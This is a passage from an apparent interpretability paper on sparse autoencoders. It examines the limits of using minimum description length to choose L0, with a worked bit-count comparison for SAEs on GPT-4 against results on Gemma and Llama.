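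Choosing L0 this way is also difficult in practice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that MDL can only compare SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error. At a fixed width, changing L0 changes the error, so a practitioner would have to vary the width as well and train enough SAEs to find several with matching errors. They would also have to decide how much error to accept, and that decision could affect which L0 they choose.

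For a large language model, the formula may hardly limit sparsity. By the scaling law of Gao and colleagues, an SAE on GPT-4 can reach an error of 0.34 with 131,072 latents and k = 128, or with roughly 2.4 million latents and k = 32. At 7 bits per value, the first SAE's description takes about 3,070 bits and the second's about 900, because the second has a quarter as many active latents and a dictionary nearly 19 times as wide adds only about 4 bits for each. The 2.4 million figure is an extrapolation, but the difference in bits is too large for that to matter much. By MDL, a very wide SAE with few active latents would be better here, whereas the experiments on Gemma and Llama suggest that, at 32,768 latents, most SAEs already have too few active latents.
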